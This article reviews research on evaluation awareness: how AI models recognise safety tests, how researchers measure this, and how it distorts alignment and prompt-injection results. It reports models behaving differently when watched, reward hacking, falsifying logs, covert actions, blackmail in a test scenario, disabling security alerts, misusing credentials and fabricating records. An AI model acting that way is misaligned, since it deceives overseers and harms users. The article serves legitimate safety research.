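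*WARP* tested browser agents in 4,608 runs on four published benchmarks for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. When asked what a run was for, the models classified more than half of the runs on every benchmark as evaluations. An explicit cue that a run was a test made attacks less successful, so the published attack rates may be lower than the rates in real use.

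The last two results are from *The prompt is the tell not the reasoning trace*. The same sentence had opposite effects on the two models, so a tester can't apply a standard correction for awareness. Opus 4.7 may have treated the mention of safety researchers as a sign that the request was legitimate, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

Training can also teach a model to behave differently when it is tested. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model, "Hacker Opus", cheated on benchmarks. On ethical tasks unrelated to hacking or grading, it did no worse than the regular model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling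 it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

### How researchers measure awareness

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises a test is to count how often it mentions one in its chain of thought. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) followed an early version of the reasoning model o3 through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful answers. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of runs in which the model mentioned such tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, though none of the training tasks were alignment tests. On tests of ability, the rate stayed at zero.

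They also counted what they call metagaming, a broader category that includes any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario. This was hard to count because words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly came to refer to such oversight during training, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to notice.

A model may also recognise a test and act on that without writing it down. In the experiment with the notice about safety researchers, neither Opus 4.7 nor Qwen3 mentioned an evaluation in its reasoning, at least on the prompts used for that comparison. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the openly available models it surveyed almost never mentioned being tested, which could mean that they rarely recognise tests or that they rarely write about it when they do.

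Schoen and Nitishinskaya had the same difficulty with a task that tempts o3 to falsify a log. Between the end of the reinforcement learning they studied and the model's release, metagaming on this task fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing about the grading.

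A second method is to ask the model directly. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports on a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, who showed nine models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each was a test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' tasks. However, models answered "test" too often and sometimes took the question itself as a clue. A model that can recognise a test when asked might still not consider the question during a task, just as GPT-5.6 Luna could recall stock movements in a quiz without using them when it traded.

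The third method is to look inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and researchers search these for patterns that appear when it processes material about tests. In Anthropic's behavioural audits, an investigator with such tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal signs connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

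cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. A figure of 43% could belong to a model that became more careful or to one that became less careful. The internal measure can also miss recognition if the researchers haven't found all the patterns that represent it, or pick up something related, such as fiction. Anthropic's own 2026 Risk Report says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

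All these measures have flaws, but the recent trend is upwards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of test awareness than for GPT-6 Astra.

### Two experiments from 2025

In 2025 OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the rate at which the model wrote that it was being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, according to figures collected by Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk. Part of the improvement might therefore have come from the model recognising the tests.

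In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research reports that covert behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and less common when they added it.

Test awareness that the model wrote down can't explain the whole improvement, though. If both figures cover the same runs, 4.5% of the runs after training mentioned a test. Even if every one of those runs would otherwise have included a covert action, the rate would have been 4.9% instead of 0.4%, still well below 13%. Awareness that the model didn't write down could explain the rest, but nobody knows how common that was.

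Anthropic tried to find out whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests without saying so in its output. Its researchers found internal patterns associated with fake or suspicious content and suppressed them while the model took alignment tests. According to Longterm Wiki, the misbehaviour rate rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The 0% rate had therefore depended at least partly on whatever those patterns represent.

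Suppressing a pattern may also damage something else, such as the model's general caution, so the 1% to 9% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in real use. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* argues that such experiments are still worthwhile when a model has a perfect score, because any misbehaviour they uncover is worth reporting. They are less useful for a model that already fails, because better behaviour after the change is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

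### Worse in the test than at work

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study for OpenAI that covered six models, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared a safety test with matching situations from real work, which they drew from anonymised Codex logs. The test, called "Respecting Warnings", checks what an agent does when it comes across a warning during a long task.

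Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models heeded warnings less often in the test than in real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning described the situation as an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

The rates for real work are surprisingly high, given that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations. One possible reason is that Hsu and Arnesen looked only at situations comparable to the test, and a real warning in the middle of a task may well look like a trap. The models and the counting methods may also have differed.

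What mattered most was the purpose that a model attributed to the test:

| Test runs | Share in which the agent heeded the warning |
| --- | --- |
| The model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings | 61.3% |
| The model inferred that the test was about resisting injected instructions | 22.8% |
| All runs | 46.1% |

A model that recognises a test can still fail it by guessing wrongly what is being tested. Suppose an agent has to tidy up a database and finds a note saying that nobody may delete a certain table without the owner's approval. The agent should stop and ask if the note is a genuine warning, but ignore it if an attacker planted it to obstruct the user's task. If the warning is genuine and the agent mistakes the exercise for a test of prompt injection, it will ignore the note, as that test would reward, and fail.

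These percentages alone don't prove that the guess caused the failure, because some scenarios may both resemble prompt injection and contain less convincing warnings. So Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the agents. Telling agents only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose or an incorrect one changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

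The improvement is less surprising than the drop, because telling an agent that a test is about respecting warnings comes close to telling it to respect them. The same sentence would probably help in real work too. The drop after the agent was told an incorrect purpose is better evidence that a misunderstanding can make a model look less safe than it is. The experiment may also explain why one line changed Fable 5.2's behaviour so much in peralice's test. That line mentioned a benchmark of agents' behaviour, which gives away part of the purpose.

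Incorrect guesses could explain much of the gap. If the models had guessed correctly in every run and succeeded 61.3% of the time, the overall success rate would have been 15 points higher. That increase is larger than the smallest gap but less than half of the largest. The models with the largest gaps also guessed incorrectly most often, so their success rates would have risen by more than the average.

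Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched test and real cases only approximately and that six models are too few for firm conclusions. Poor matching could produce a gap even if a model did not recognise the test. For example, a model that heeds 90% of clear warnings and 40% of ambiguous ones would heed 65% of all warnings in a test where half are clear, but 80% in real work where 80% are clear. The 15-point difference would be due to ordinary distribution shift.

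### Tests mistaken for puzzles

Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in Gemini, using three public tests chosen because Gemini's results on them were striking. One test is a set of 40 office scenarios. For example, the model may have to make up missing patient records to get a clinic through an audit. In another test, an employee is about to wipe the model, and the model has found evidence of the employee's affair that it could use for blackmail.

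The third is a guessing game in which the model has 15 attempts to find a number between 1 and 1,024. After each wrong guess it gets a hint to go higher or lower, but 30% of these hints are false. Fifteen such hints carry less than two bits of information, and identifying one number among 1,024 takes ten, so a model that doesn't cheat will usually fail. The prompt includes an instruction not to cheat, but Gemini often looked up the answer, even when the prompt also allowed it to give up.

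A language model judge read Gemini's reasoning and identified the runs in which Gemini clearly regarded the scenario as artificial. In those runs, Gemini acted unethically almost as often as it did overall, but this average combined two opposite effects. Gemini behaved better than usual when its reasoning described the scenario as a safety test or a trap, and worse when it described the scenario as a puzzle or a simulation without real consequences. In one run of the blackmail scenario, for instance, Gemini called the situation "a classic puzzle setup" and blackmail its solution.

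The study doesn't show that these interpretations caused the behaviour, as Google DeepMind acknowledges. A model inclined to cheat could also be inclined to describe its situation as a game. But *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found the same association in another model, Qwen3-32B, which complied with requests from a safety dataset 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its limits.

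A failure in such a test is hard to interpret. People do things in games and plays that would be wrong elsewhere, and a model that blackmails a fictional employee may never blackmail a real one. But a model that readily treats a task as a puzzle may do the same at work whenever a real problem resembles one. Google DeepMind concludes that alignment tests often don't provide even a one-sided bound on the rate of misbehaviour, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the measured one.

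### How much a clean alignment test is worth

The more likely a misaligned model is to fail an alignment test, the more a pass counts as evidence of alignment. If an aligned model always passes and a misaligned model passes with probability q, a pass multiplies the odds of misalignment by q, the same rule as for a clean benchmark run. If a misaligned model would also always pass, q is 1 and the result is no reason for confidence.

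Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it doesn't recognise as tests and never in those it does. A developer who thinks a model is equally likely to be misaligned or not runs it on 1,000 tasks and sees no misbehaviour.

| Recognition by the misaligned model | q | Probability of misalignment after the clean result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It never recognises a test | 0.00004 | 0.004% |
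| It recognises each task separately, with a probability of 90% | 0.37 | 27% |
| It has a 90% chance of recognising the whole set, and otherwise recognises none | 0.90 | 47% |

Increasing the number of tasks to 10,000 would lower the probability of misalignment to about 0.005% in the second case. In the third case, the probability would stay at 47% however many tasks the developer added, because q can't fall below 0.90. The third case is realistic when all the tasks share a format, since a model that recognises one will probably recognise the others.

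Developers can estimate q by deliberately training a model to misbehave and checking whether the test catches it. An ordinary test can do badly at this. With no grader visible, Hacker Opus passed ethical tests about as well as the regular model. The estimate is only a rough guide, because a model that becomes misaligned by accident may behave differently from one trained to misbehave.

A failed test can be weak evidence too. If misaligned models fail a particular task 60% of the time and acceptable ones fail it 50% of the time because they misread its purpose, one failure multiplies the odds of misalignment by only 1.2.

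Making tests more realistic should reduce errors in both directions. For this reason, the UK government's AI Security Institute built a tool that simulates realistic deployment environments. Williams and colleagues found that models judged replayed conversations to be tests about as rarely as they did real conversations. The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* also suggests keeping information about evaluations out of training data. But Google DeepMind notes that surprising behaviour is hard to provoke without some drama in the scenario, and the drama makes the test easier to recognise.

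### Ranking models with a flawed test

A test can misestimate every model's rate of misbehaviour and still rank the models correctly. OpenAI says that models that did better in Hsu and Arnesen's test also tended to do better in real work. A developer choosing which of two versions to release may need only the ranking.

The test ranks models reliably only if their rates in real work differ by more than their gaps between real work and the test do. Suppose one model heeds 90% of warnings in real work and another heeds 85%. With a gap of 37.4 points, the first would score 52.6% in the test. With a gap of 10.2 points, the second would score 74.8% and appear much safer. Given the range of gaps in the study, the test could rank two models in the wrong order if their real rates are less than 27 points apart.

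There is some evidence that improving a test score can improve real behaviour. In July 2026 OpenAI described tests it had built from failures observed during internal use of a model that works on long tasks. Doing better on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. The tests were probably better proxies than invented dilemmas because their scenarios came from real work.

### Three kinds of measurement

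In December 2026 OpenAI described how it combines fixed tests, observation during training and use, and adversarial audits.

The fixed tests cover known problems, such as bypassing restrictions or concealing an obstacle from the user. Like other benchmarks, they are good at catching regressions. They become less reliable as models improve, because a newer model may easily recognise that a scenario is artificial when earlier models did not.

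Observing models in use covers a wider range of tasks, including ones that no test writer thought of. For example, OpenAI found that an agent had disabled security alerts because a user had asked it not to send Slack messages. The scenarios are less artificial, but monitors miss some misbehaviour, and when a safeguard blocks an action, nobody sees what the model would have done next. Changes in users and tasks make it hard to compare models. Much of the evidence also comes from OpenAI's own staff, as in the Codex simulations.

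Replaying real conversations makes comparisons easier, but it again gives the model some chance of recognising the test. When an agent uses a simulated tool, an inconsistency in the made-up result can reveal that the environment is artificial.

In an adversarial audit, AI agents use a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour in another model. They change the task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. OpenAI's audits have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, and models that fabricated replacement records without telling the user. An audit can find failures that are too rare for ordinary monitoring to catch, or too dangerous to leave undiscovered until they happen in use.

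An audit that looks for failures doesn't measure how often they happen. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own audits. These deliberately look for interesting failures and often tailor a scenario to particular models, so a lower failure rate for another model may only mean that the auditors haven't found the version of the scenario that would make it fail. The audited model may also recognise the audit.

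The three methods can correct one another to some extent. OpenAI turns confirmed audit findings into fixed tests, and Hsu and Arnesen's team has begun to track the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use. That comparison needs enough real cases. Agents see warnings often enough for a developer to count how many they heed, but a developer can't wait for a series of disasters to measure the error in a test for them.
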